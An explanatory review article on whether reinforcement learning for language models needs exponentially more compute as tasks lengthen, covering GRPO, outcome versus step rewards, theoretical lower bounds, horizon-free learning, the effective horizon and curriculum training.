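# Does reinforcement learning on longer tasks need exponentially more compute?

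## What the question asks

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries a task, a checker scores the result, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to teach large language models to work through hard mathematics and to write software over many steps. Training on longer tasks takes more compute, and researchers disagree about how much more. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) found that a standard method needed exponentially more attempts as their tasks grew longer. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much slower growth on logic puzzles. Both results can be right, because the two teams lengthened different tasks and trained under different conditions.

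### How the training works

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities are its policy, the rule it uses to choose the next token. Before RL, developers usually pre-train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting policy already gives some probability, called its coverage, to good solutions.

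An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, defines an episode as running from a fixed start to success, failure or time-out. In mathematics, an episode may be a chain of reasoning that ends in an answer. In software, it may take hundreds of turns, in which the model reads files, edits code and runs tests.

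An outcome reward is a single score for the final result. Wang and colleagues, for instance, give 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. A step reward also scores the intermediate steps.

The update then changes the model's parameters. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the program compares each attempt with the group:

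advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If the model makes eight attempts and one succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the failures. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so when a mistake in the second half makes an attempt fail, the update also lowers the probability of the tokens in a flawless first half. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

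### Units of length

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps needed to finish it. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) builds such tasks by chaining school arithmetic problems, so that each answer feeds into the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the money still needed to buy the wallet sets the length of a letter in the third. This chain has a horizon of three, and an error in any of the problems normally makes the final answer wrong. Horizon differs from context length, which is the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. Chen and colleagues point out that software that summarises earlier work can let a model with a short context work through a long task.

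Researchers measure task length in different units. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) counts actions. Wang and colleagues use proof depth, the number of levels of inference between the given facts and the conclusion. Other work uses tokens or hours of human labour.

The answer can depend on the unit used to measure task length. A proof in which every conclusion rests on two others, down through ten levels, has a depth of 10 but contains 1,023 inferences. Each further level roughly doubles the number of inferences. If training compute also doubled with each level, it would grow exponentially with depth but only in proportion to the number of inferences.

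Counting a model's steps is also a problem, because models take very different numbers of steps to do the same work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and Gemini 3.8 Flash took 166, though their median running times were 36 and 40 minutes. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, the agent with the longest running time had the fewest recorded steps, partly because the software around each model counts steps differently.

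Mistakes also lengthen a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one of their cases, an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was, copy it and start a server. It sent the question to the wrong person and spent 81 of its 98 turns waiting for a reply.

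Human working time avoids that difficulty but has others. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures the human labour a model can replace, and METR warns against reading it as the time a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the human times as probable overestimates, because the people who took the tests had less context than professionals have in their own jobs. Human time also does not reliably track how difficult a task is for a model. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests models on everyday computer work, 44% of the tasks in the easiest category for people were hard for the agents.

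### The argument for exponential cost

In the simplest argument, a task has h steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, so an episode succeeds with probability p^h. With p = 0.9, the model succeeds in 35% of episodes at 10 steps and in about 1 in 38,000 at 100 steps.

A learner that receives only an outcome reward needs, on average, 1/p^h episodes to get its first success, and each added step multiplies that number by 1/p. In the 100-step example, with groups of eight attempts, only about one group in 4,700 contains a success, and the other groups don't change the model. Fu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a small simulated task that took more than 12 million samples to produce one success.

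The idea also applies when task length is measured by how long the task takes a human. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* shows that if a model has a constant, independent chance of failing in each equal stretch of a task, its time horizon behaves like a half-life. The model succeeds 50% of the time at that length, 25% at twice the length and about 0.1% at ten times the length.

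The chance of success can fall exponentially with task length even if the steps aren't independent. It is always the product of the chances of getting each step right given that all the earlier ones were right. If each of those conditional chances is 0.9 or lower, the chance of completing h steps is at most 0.9^h. The decline is slower than exponential only if the chance of failure falls quickly enough at later steps. For example, if the chance of failing at step j after completing the earlier steps is 1/(j + 1), the chance of success is 1/(h + 1), so a 100-step task succeeds about once in 101 episodes. Evidence from real models is mixed. Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concludes that failure rates probably fall during a task, while Motwani and colleagues find that p^h overestimates success on chained arithmetic.

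A larger gap in the argument is that p^h assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the chance of success at 100 steps from 1 in 38,000 to 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* starts from this effect, in which small gains in step accuracy compound into much longer tasks. So 1/p^h is the expected number of attempts the starting policy needs for a first success. It determines the compute needed for training only if the learner has no more efficient way to raise p, such as practice on shorter tasks or a score for each step.

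The argument also assumes that only a fully correct chain earns the reward. The logic puzzles of Wang and colleagues are multiple-choice questions with four options, so a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time at any depth. Successes never become exponentially rare there, although many of them teach the model nothing useful about proofs.

### Linear, power-law and exponential growth

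Growth is exponential when each added step multiplies the required compute by a constant factor. Under a power law, compute is proportional to the horizon raised to a fixed exponent γ, so each doubling of the horizon multiplies compute by a constant factor. Linear growth is the power law with γ = 1. The table sets compute at 10 steps to 1, and its exponential row uses the example above, where each added step multiplies compute by 1/0.9.

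| Growth of cost | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps | 160 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Power law (γ = 2) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2.9 | 24 | 1,600 | 7.3 million |

At 20 steps, the exponential requires less compute than the power law. At 40 steps, the two are still close enough that noisy measurements can fail to distinguish them. An experiment over a narrow range of lengths can therefore support the wrong curve, and a good fit over that range is weak evidence about tasks ten times longer.

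Compute can also grow quickly under a power law. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, doubling the proof depth about doubled the training needed in the simplest logic and multiplied it by about six in the richest. Most studies of how RL scales can't provide such figures because, as a commenter observes in the online discussion *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, they tend to take a game of a given length and measure how performance improves with more episodes. They don't measure how much training a longer version of the same game would need.

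### Episodes and compute

Theorists usually count episodes. The number a learner needs to reach a given performance is its sample complexity. Developers pay for RL compute, the computation spent on generating episodes and updating the model, and the two quantities can grow at different rates:

RL compute ≈ number of episodes × tokens per episode × compute per token

If a task twice as long needs the same number of episodes, and each episode has twice as many tokens, compute at least doubles. If the number of episodes also grows with the square of the task length, compute grows at least with the cube. For a fixed number of actions, longer tasks mean fewer complete tasks. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) includes a set of supervised training runs with 800 example actions each, enough for 200 complete tasks of four steps, 100 of eight steps or 50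 of sixteen.

A single episode already takes a lot of compute for frontier models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the first version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 12,000 tokens for a competition mathematics problem. Its guess for OpenAI's o3 is a million output tokens on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. However long the episode, a pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 38,000 attempts, the reward conveys about 0.0004 bits per episode.

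Longer tasks reduce the information gained per token in two ways. A pass/fail reward gives at most one bit per episode, and that bit is spread over more tokens in proportion to the episode's length, so long tasks would take a lot of compute even if successes stayed common. Successes also become rarer as tasks get longer, which makes the compute needed grow exponentially. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit.

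Wang and colleagues measure cost mainly by the number of RL training steps, meaning updates to the model. If deeper proofs also take more tokens to write out, compute grows faster than the number of steps.

### The task, the help and the update rule

Three things could make training compute grow exponentially with task length, and a combination lock illustrates how they differ. The lock has h dials with ten digits each and opens on only one combination.

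If the lock gives no feedback until it opens, a learner with no prior knowledge must search among 10^h combinations. This exponential growth comes from the task, and no update rule can shorten the search, because each failed attempt rules out only one combination.

Now suppose that each dial clicks on its correct digit. The combination is as long as before, but the learner can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 10h trials. Practice locks would help as much. The learner would start with a lock that has only the first dial, then open one with the first two, and so on, needing at most ten trials for each. A better starting policy also helps. If the learner guesses every digit afresh on each attempt and gets each one right with probability 0.9, it opens a ten-dial lock without clicks in about three attempts, compared with about ten billion for blind guessing. The number of attempts still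 grows exponentially with the number of dials, but each added dial multiplies it by a much smaller factor. The learner is given the clicks, practice locks and good first guesses. For a language model, these correspond to step rewards, a curriculum that starts with short tasks and lengthens them, and the coverage of the pre-trained policy.

The update rule is how the learner uses the feedback it receives. If the rule ignored the clicks and used only whether the lock opened, the learner would again have to search among 10^h combinations, even though it could open the same lock in 10h trials with a better rule.

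Asking whether the exponential growth in compute comes from "the problem or the algorithm" leaves out what the learner is given. People who overlook this may blame the tasks when outcome-only training fails on long ones, even though a score for each step would have made it work. They may also credit the algorithm when a curriculum succeeds, even though the same algorithm would have failed without the shorter tasks. Wang and colleagues can separate these explanations because they vary the logic, the mix of proof depths in training and the RL algorithm independently.

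Rewarding individual steps requires a way to recognise a good step, just as a lock that clicks at the right digit needs a mechanism that recognises that digit. Fu and colleagues avoid exponential growth by rewarding progress along a reference solution, but somebody has to supply that solution for every task. A problem that nobody has solved may have no reference solution.

Forecasts of RL compute depend on which explanation is correct. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* proposes estimating training compute by splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon, so an error about how compute depends on horizon carries into the total. Developers have limited room for such an error. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the large increases in RL compute so far were possible only because they began from a very low base, and that such increases will soon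 be impractical. If the exponential belongs to the task, more compute extends the horizon by only a few steps. If it comes from missing help, a forecast has to include the cost of graders, reference solutions and shorter tasks as well as the compute. If it comes from the update rule, a better rule could remove it with the same data and rewards. On the figures in the table, a forecaster who assumed exponential growth when compute actually rose with the square of the horizon would overestimate the compute needed to go from 10 steps to 160 by a factor of more than 28,000.

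## Theorems about what any learner must pay

A lower bound is a number of episodes such that every algorithm needs at least that many on some task of a given kind, and an upper bound is a number that is enough for at least one algorithm on all tasks of that kind. If a lower bound grows exponentially with the horizon, a better update rule can't remove the growth. Known bounds range from exponential growth to none, depending mainly on what the learner can observe and how many situations it has to tell apart.

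### The combination lock

Theorists generalise the combination lock to H steps, with A possible actions at each step and a reward of 1 only for the one correct sequence. With A = 2 and H = 20, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

If the learner sees only the final reward and every sequence is equally likely to be the right one, no algorithm can do better than trying the sequences one by one without repeats. This takes about 524,000 guesses on average, because the right sequence is equally likely to be anywhere in the order. A learner that guesses at random, with repeats, needs about twice as many.

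*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves a general version. For any algorithm, there is a deterministic task that requires about A^H/2 episodes for a 50% chance of finding the best policy. Exhaustive search needs no more than that on any deterministic task, so the bound is tight.

The learner may be able to see the first step at which it went wrong, even if the reward still comes only at the end. In a maze, for instance, a wrong turn might lead into a visibly different room. Each failed episode then rules out one action at one step and confirms all the actions before it. The lock has H(A − 1) wrong actions, so the learner succeeds within H(A − 1) + 1 episodes. For the 20-step lock that is at most 21 episodes, and 11 on average. At 100 steps the maximum is 101, while a learner that sees only the final reward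 needs about 6 × 10^29 on average.

If the learner were told at every step whether its action was right, even after its first mistake, it could solve a two-action lock of any length in two episodes. Few real tasks give that much feedback, because a mistake often changes what the right next step is.

Visible mistakes don't help a learner that chooses its actions at random until it first receives a reward. It opens the 20-step lock about once in a million episodes. To benefit from seeing its mistakes, a learner has to repeat the actions it knows to be right and try something new at the first step where it doesn't know the right action. Theorists call this strategic exploration. For R-MAX, an algorithm that explores this way, Laidlaw and colleagues give a bound of S × A × H steps on deterministic tasks, where S is the number of distinct situations, or states, the learner can be in. The lock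 with visible mistakes has 21 states, one for each step and one for having failed, so the bound is 21 × 2 × 20 = 840 steps, or 42 episodes.

The same formula gives a huge number when the learner can't see its mistakes. The learner can then tell situations apart only by the actions it has taken so far, so each history of actions counts as a separate state, and the 20-step lock has more than a million of them. Both versions have the same length and reward, so the formula's results differ because they have different numbers of states.

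### Horizon-free learning

Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that, even with a fixed number of states, the number of episodes a learner needs must grow polynomially with the horizon H (the length of an episode), probably in proportion to it. The upper bound for every algorithm known at the time grew at least that fast, but no lower bound required any growth. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only as a power of log H.

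The result assumes that the states and actions are few enough to list and that the same rules govern every step. It also assumes that rewards are never negative and add up to at most 1 in any episode. Without this scaling, longer episodes would offer a larger total reward, which alone would make a fixed accuracy harder to reach. The learner must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The whole reward may arrive at the last step, so the theorem covers tasks that reward only the outcome.

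The algorithm needs fewer episodes because it reuses them. Whenever the learner takes an action in some state, it records what happened. To evaluate a new policy, it can often assemble an artificial episode from these records. It looks up the policy's action in the current state, takes the next unused record for that state and action, moves to the state that followed in the record, and repeats. It collects a real episode only when it would otherwise be too likely to run out of records. Longer episodes supply more records. With ten states and a thousand steps, an episode visits each state 100 times on average.

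The right policy isn't known in advance, so the algorithm evaluates a list of policies that is certain to contain a good one. The length of the list grows as a power of H, but the number of episodes needed to evaluate every policy on it grows only with the logarithm of that length, which is why the bound contains the logarithm of H. The algorithm is impractical because the list is exponentially long in the number of states and actions.

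Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the logarithm. Their algorithm needs the same number of episodes at any horizon, but that number grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and two actions, the main factor in the bound is at least 20^10, or about 10 trillion, if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1 or more. For a learner with a simulator, a program that returns the outcome of any action from any state the learner chooses, their bound is also independent of the horizon and grows only with the sixth power of the number of states.

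Zhou and Gu (2022), in *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, credit Zhang and colleagues (2021) with the first computationally efficient algorithm for listable states whose data requirement grows only with powers of log H. They report that Zhang and colleagues removed the dependence on H altogether in 2022.

Zhou and Gu extended horizon-free learning to some tasks with too many states to list. They assume that the task's rules are a weighted mixture of d known models, so the learner has to find only d weights. Its regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy, is then at most roughly d√K, regardless of the number of states. The average loss per episode therefore falls below ε after about d²/ε² episodes.

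The table leaves out constants and minor logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted loss.

| Result | Episodes needed | Growth with horizon | Growth with number of states | Efficient to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Du and colleagues | S^5 A^4 (log H)^3 / ε^3 | Logarithmic | Fifth power | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (2021) | SA/ε^2 + S^2 A/ε | Logarithmic | At most quadratic | Yes |
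| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S) / ε^5 | None | Exponential | No |
| Zhou and Gu | d^2/ε^2 | Logarithmic | None, but quadratic in d | Yes |

For ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the main terms in Zhang and colleagues' bound add up to 4,000 episodes. If H rises from a thousand to a million, a bound proportional to H grows a thousandfold, while one that contains (log H)^3 grows about eightfold.

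These bounds count episodes. Because longer episodes take more computation, a horizon-free learner's compute still grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

The theorems also hold the number of states fixed, but longer tasks often have more states. Even the lock with visible mistakes gains a state for every step added. The bounds then grow with the horizon because S does, and for the efficient algorithm of Zhang and colleagues this growth is at most quadratic, ignoring logarithmic factors. A task whose rules change from step to step has a similar problem, because the learner has to treat each state at each step as a separate state. The resources needed for learning therefore grow polynomially with the horizon only if the number of states grows no faster than polynomially, or if the task has some other structure that the learner can use.

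### When the states are too many to list

When there are too many states to list, a learner has to generalise from the ones it has visited. It usually does this by describing each state and action with d numbers, called features, and learning how they relate to future reward. It tries to learn the optimal value of an action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts perfectly afterwards.

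Theorists often assume that this value is linear in the features:

optimal value of action a in state s = θ1 × feature 1 + ... + θd × feature d

The learner knows the features but not the weights θ. In ordinary regression, it could estimate d weights from little more than d examples. If RL worked the same way, the number of examples needed with good features would not depend on the number of states.

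Du (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that the number of samples needed can be exponential when the features capture the values closely but not perfectly. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that even perfect features aren't enough. When the values are exactly linear in the features and the learner has a simulator, the worst-case number of queries is still exponential in the number of features d or the horizon H, whichever gives the smaller number.

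The proof uses a family of tasks, each with one secret action that is the best choice in almost every state. The number of possible actions is exponential in a power of d, so a learner is unlikely to find the secret action by trial and error. At the first step, the secret action has a large advantage in expected reward, but each wrong action moves the learner one step deeper, where that advantage is smaller by a constant factor. Wrong actions give informative rewards only at the last step, when the difference is exponentially small and hidden by random noise. The learner can therefore either guess among exponentially many actions or take exponentially many measurements to detect the difference.

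*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) rules out the tiny difference by requiring the best action to beat the second-best by at least a fixed amount in every state. This requirement reduces the number of samples needed to a polynomial if the learner has a simulator, but without one the number is still exponential in the smaller of d and H.

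In the example, the task can end early at every step. The learner gets information about the secret action only by choosing it or by surviving to the last step. The chance of surviving each step is at most 3/4, so the chance of surviving 100 steps is at most about one in three trillion. A learner with a simulator can start at the last step and get the information there, but a learner without one has to survive the earlier steps first.

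Good features aren't enough because they don't supply the examples needed to fit the weights. In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct answer. An RL learner can measure the optimal value of an early action only if it acts perfectly afterwards, and it doesn't yet know how to do that. It can start at the last step and work backwards, but errors in its estimates for late steps carry over into earlier ones and can multiply at each step. Weisz and colleagues analyse a standard method of this kind, and their upper bound for it contains the factor d^(H+1). Expert demonstrations can solve the problem because they show which actions to take. Du proves an exponential difference between the number of samples needed for RL and for learning from demonstrations.

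Both lower bounds for exactly linear values use an exponential number of actions, so they left open whether tasks with few actions would be easier. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that the exponential bound holds even if the number of actions grows only as the fourth root of d or the square root of H, whichever is smaller. The paper's planner, TensorPlan, requires a simulator, and the number of queries it makes is polynomial only when the number of actions stays fixed.

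Some stronger assumptions also make the resources a learner needs polynomial. One is that the values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in the features, which lets a learner with a simulator improve its policy step by step. Another is that both the rules and the rewards are deterministic. For this case, Weisz and colleagues cite a result by Wen and Van Roy in which the learner acts suboptimally at most d times over any number of episodes.

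This result is consistent with the exponential lower bound for the lock, even though the lock is also deterministic, because d would have to be very large. A learner can fail more than a million times on the 20-step lock, so any single set of features that made the values linear for every possible combination would need more than a million features. A smaller set works only if it already contains information about which combination is right.

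### The effective horizon

RL often works much better in practice than these worst cases suggest. Systems that combine RL with neural networks usually explore by choosing some actions at random. This is exponentially slow on the lock, but these systems learn to play many video games well. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan looked for a property that separates tasks where random exploration works from tasks where it fails.

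Researchers built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen game benchmark and 33 small grid worlds. The horizons range from 10 to 200 actions. They used a program to list every state in each environment, which let them calculate the best policy exactly. They then ran two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps in each environment. PPO found the best policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

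In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest average reward if all later actions were random. PPO succeeded in 80 of the 104 environments where this rule works and in 15 of the 51 where it doesn't.

The researchers turned the rule into an algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy), which chooses one action at a time:

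1. From the current point, it lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. It tries each sequence in m episodes, choosing all later actions at random.
3. It averages the total reward for each sequence and keeps the first action of the best one.
4. It moves forward one step and repeats the process.

This takes H × A^k × m episodes. Let m_k be the smallest m that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy when it looks ahead k steps. The effective horizon, written E here, is

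E = the smallest value of k + log_A(m_k) over all k

With the best k, GORP needs H × A^E episodes, or H² × A^E steps. Both counts grow exponentially with E, while the worst-case bound grows exponentially with H. E is small when a short search followed by random play is enough to reveal the best next action.

In the 20-step lock, the size of E depends on the reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, a right first action followed by random choices opens the lock on average once in 524,288 episodes, so GORP needs hundreds of thousands of attempts to tell the two first actions apart. E is then about as large as H. If the learner instead gets one point for each right action before its first mistake, a right first action always earns at least one point and a wrong one earns none, so a single attempt with each is enough. GORP then opens the lock in 40 episodes.

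GORP uses only the total reward from an episode, so it works just as well if all the points arrive at the end. A delayed reward is therefore not enough to make the number of attempts needed exponential. The all-or-nothing lock takes many attempts to open because an attempt with 19 right actions gets the same score as one with none.

The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway lie between these extremes. The game has three actions, and the worst-case bound is about 10^25 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective-horizon bound is more than 100 times too high, compared with more than 10^18 times for the worst-case bound.

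To test the idea more broadly, the researchers compared several theoretical bounds with the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed. For each bound, the table gives the rank correlation, the median factor by which the bound was wrong, and how accurately it predicted whether the algorithm would succeed. The planning-window bound ignores rewards more than a fixed number of steps ahead.

| Bound | Correlation (PPO / DQN) | Median error factor (PPO / DQN) | Accuracy (PPO / DQN) |
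|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 63% / 76% |
| Strategic exploration | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |

The effective horizon predicts how the environments rank for PPO and DQN about as well as either algorithm's results predict the ranking for the other. The correlation between the two algorithms' results is 0.77. The effective horizon is clearly more accurate than the other bounds for PPO, but its advantage for DQN is negligible. These accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best cut-off for each bound using the same environments on which they measured its accuracy.

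The evidence is weaker for changes to the reward. The researchers made 77 versions of the grid worlds with extra rewards for progress and compared the predicted change in the amount of training needed with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.70.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, extended the theory to tasks with random outcomes. They made the BRIDGE environments random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. Their algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random, but it estimates values with a neural network, so it can generalise to states it hasn't visited. It solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It never succeeded where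 both PPO and DQN failed, as one would expect if all three depend on the same property. The researchers tuned SQIRL's settings separately for each environment, which gave it an advantage.

The number of episodes GORP needs depends on how E changes as a task gets longer. If E stays constant, the number grows in proportion to H. If E grows like c × log_A(H), then A^E equals H^c and the number follows a power law in H. If E grows in proportion to H, the number grows exponentially. The published correlations compare different environments, so they don't show which of these patterns a single task follows as it gets longer.

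### Applying the theorems to language models

The lock example proves that no algorithm can efficiently learn every long task from an all-or-nothing outcome reward. A language model could face such a task if, for example, it had to recover a random password from a program that returns only "correct" or "incorrect". Most programming tasks provide more information. A compiler points to the line where it failed, and separate tests can show which parts of a program work. A proof may provide less, because a false intermediate claim can go unnoticed until the end. The theorem doesn't establish how many of the tasks developers care about resemble the lock.

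Its lower bound also leaves out the coverage of a pre-trained model, which theorems about particular training methods take into account.

The horizon-free theorems are hard to apply to language models because there are too many states. A model's state is normally all the text so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of only ten tokens. A model therefore rarely returns to exactly the same state and can't reuse its records as the algorithm of Wang, Du and colleagues does. It has to generalise across different texts that put it in a similar position. If a task has few underlying situations and the model can identify them, something like a horizon-free result might hold, but these theorems don't prove it.

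A model's internal representations won't necessarily solve the problem, because learning can be exponentially hard even when the optimal values are exactly linear in its features. However, the lower bounds don't prove that language models face this difficulty. They rely on specially built tasks, and the examples with exactly linear values contain random rewards or random transitions. Adding a token to a text and checking an answer against a stored solution are both deterministic. The favourable theorem for deterministic tasks assumes that the optimal values are exactly linear in a modest number of known features, which is a very strong condition for mathematics or programming.

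Text also gives developers part of what a simulator provides, because they can return to any point in an earlier attempt and let the model continue from there. The simulator in the theorems can also start from states the learner has never reached, such as the second-to-last step of a correct proof. To do the same, a developer needs a correct proof or some other way to produce that state.

Researchers can't calculate the effective horizon of a realistic language task, because the exact calculation needs a full list of states, but the definition suggests a test they could run. Starting from a partial solution, they could sample many continuations from the model after a good next step and after a bad one, and compare the average scores. The reward gives useful guidance at that point if a few dozen samples show a clear difference, but not if nearly all the continuations score zero. This test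 would replace the random policy with the model, which Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's definition permits. They used policies pre-trained on human play or similar games in 82 of the BRIDGE environments, and report that the effective horizon predicted the resulting change in how much training PPO needed.

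## Theorems about particular ways of training

The bounds for all possible learners don't account for the fact that developers of language models start with a pre-trained model that already solves some tasks and update it with a policy-gradient method. Such a method, for example GRPO, samples episodes from the current policy and moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward. In simple theoretical models of this training, compute grows exponentially with the horizon if every episode has the full length and only the outcome earns a reward. With shorter practice tasks or step rewards, the growth is polynomial under several assumptions.

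### Signal and noise in long episodes

Motwani and colleagues model a long task as a chain of H steps. They write q_j for the probability that the model gets step j right after getting every earlier step right, and split it into two factors:

q_j = p × σ_j

Here p is the model's reliability on a single problem. The factor σ_j is its reliability at the extra work that comes with being late in a chain, such as carrying earlier results forward. The first step needs no such work, so σ_1 = 1. The probability of getting the first h steps right is the product

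s_h = q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_h

An episode of length h earns 1 if all its steps are right and 0 otherwise, so s_h is also the average reward. Suppose an update adjusts the parameters that control step k, and let g be the slope of q_k with respect to those parameters. When success is rare, the size of the useful signal follows in four steps:

1. The method subtracts the average reward from each episode's reward. The average is close to zero, so failed episodes barely affect the update.
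2. Each successful episode pushes the parameters by g/q_k, which is the slope of log q_k.
3. A fraction s_h of episodes succeed. The average push per episode is therefore s_h × g/q_k, and the average squared push is s_h × (g/q_k)².
4. The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the average push divided by its variance. For one episode this is about s_h²/s_h = s_h, and averaging over a batch of N episodes raises it to N × s_h.

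The ratio is thus the expected number of successes in the batch. Motwani and colleagues also prove that the expected improvement from an update is at least

noise-free improvement × ratio / (1 + ratio)

With a ratio of 1, the update achieves at least half of what it would achieve without noise, and with a ratio of 9, at least 90%.

They assume that every q_j lies between some δ and 1 − δ at the start of training, so s_H falls exponentially with H and the batch has to grow exponentially to compensate. If every q_j is 0.9, reaching a ratio of 1 takes about 38,000 episodes at 100 steps and 1.4 billion at 200.

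The proof shows that a batch of this size is enough, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. A much smaller batch usually fails because success is rare. At 100 steps, 97% of batches of 1,000 episodes contain no successes.

The average gradient shrinks too, because it is proportional to the product of all the other q's, which is about 1 in 34,000 at 100 steps. A higher learning rate can make up for this, since the curvature of s_H shrinks by the same factor as its slope, but the noise remains a problem because a higher rate enlarges the signal and the noise equally.

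The exponential requirement applies to the starting policy and eases as the model improves. On a 20-step task with every q_j at 0.5, the batch needs about a million episodes. Once every q_j reaches 0.9, it needs about eight. Training therefore uses most of its compute before the first clear improvement.

### Mastering one depth at a time

A curriculum trains on one-step tasks first, then on two-step tasks, and so on up to H steps. In the version that Motwani and colleagues analyse, the learner moves on from depth k only when q_k has reached 1 − ε. For a final success rate of c, ε must be small enough that (1 − ε)^H is at least c, so ε is about −ln(c)/H. For a 50% success rate at 100 steps, each step has to be about 99.3% reliable.

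During stage k, the model has already mastered the earlier steps, so it reaches step k in at least a fraction c of its episodes. Successes are common from the start of the stage. Towards the end, the model nearly always gets step k right when it gets there, and the information comes from the rare failures. These occur at a rate of about ε, so the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to N × ε. The batch therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/ε, which is proportional to H.

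The table compares the two batch sizes when every q_j starts at 0.9 and the target is 50%. It leaves out constant factors.

| Horizon | Starting success rate | Batch, full length only | Batch, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 1 in 194 | 194 | 72 |
| 100 steps | 1 in 38,000 | 38,000 | 144 |
| 200 steps | 1 in 1.4 billion | 1.4 billion | 289 |

If the batch grows linearly with H and each stage of the curriculum takes a constant number of updates, the number of episodes grows as H² and the number of tokens as H³, because the curriculum has H stages and its episodes average about half the full length.

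The number of updates may also grow. Motwani and colleagues assume only that the squared slope of q_k doesn't shrink faster than polynomially as q_k approaches 1. If q_k depends on a single parameter θ through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−θ), its slope is q_k(1 − q_k), which is close to ε near the end of a stage. At a fixed learning rate, the number of updates per stage then grows in proportion to H. The number of episodes grows as H³ and the number of tokens as H⁴, so doubling the horizon multiplies the number of tokens by 16. A learning rate that rises as the slope falls would reduce the exponent.

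Step rewards have a similar effect without a schedule. In the analysis, the model earns a point at each step if everything up to that step is right. The signal for step k then depends on the probability of reaching it, s_(k−1), rather than the probability of finishing the whole task. The model learns the early steps first, which lets it reach the later ones often enough to learn them too. The batch again needs to grow only in proportion to H.

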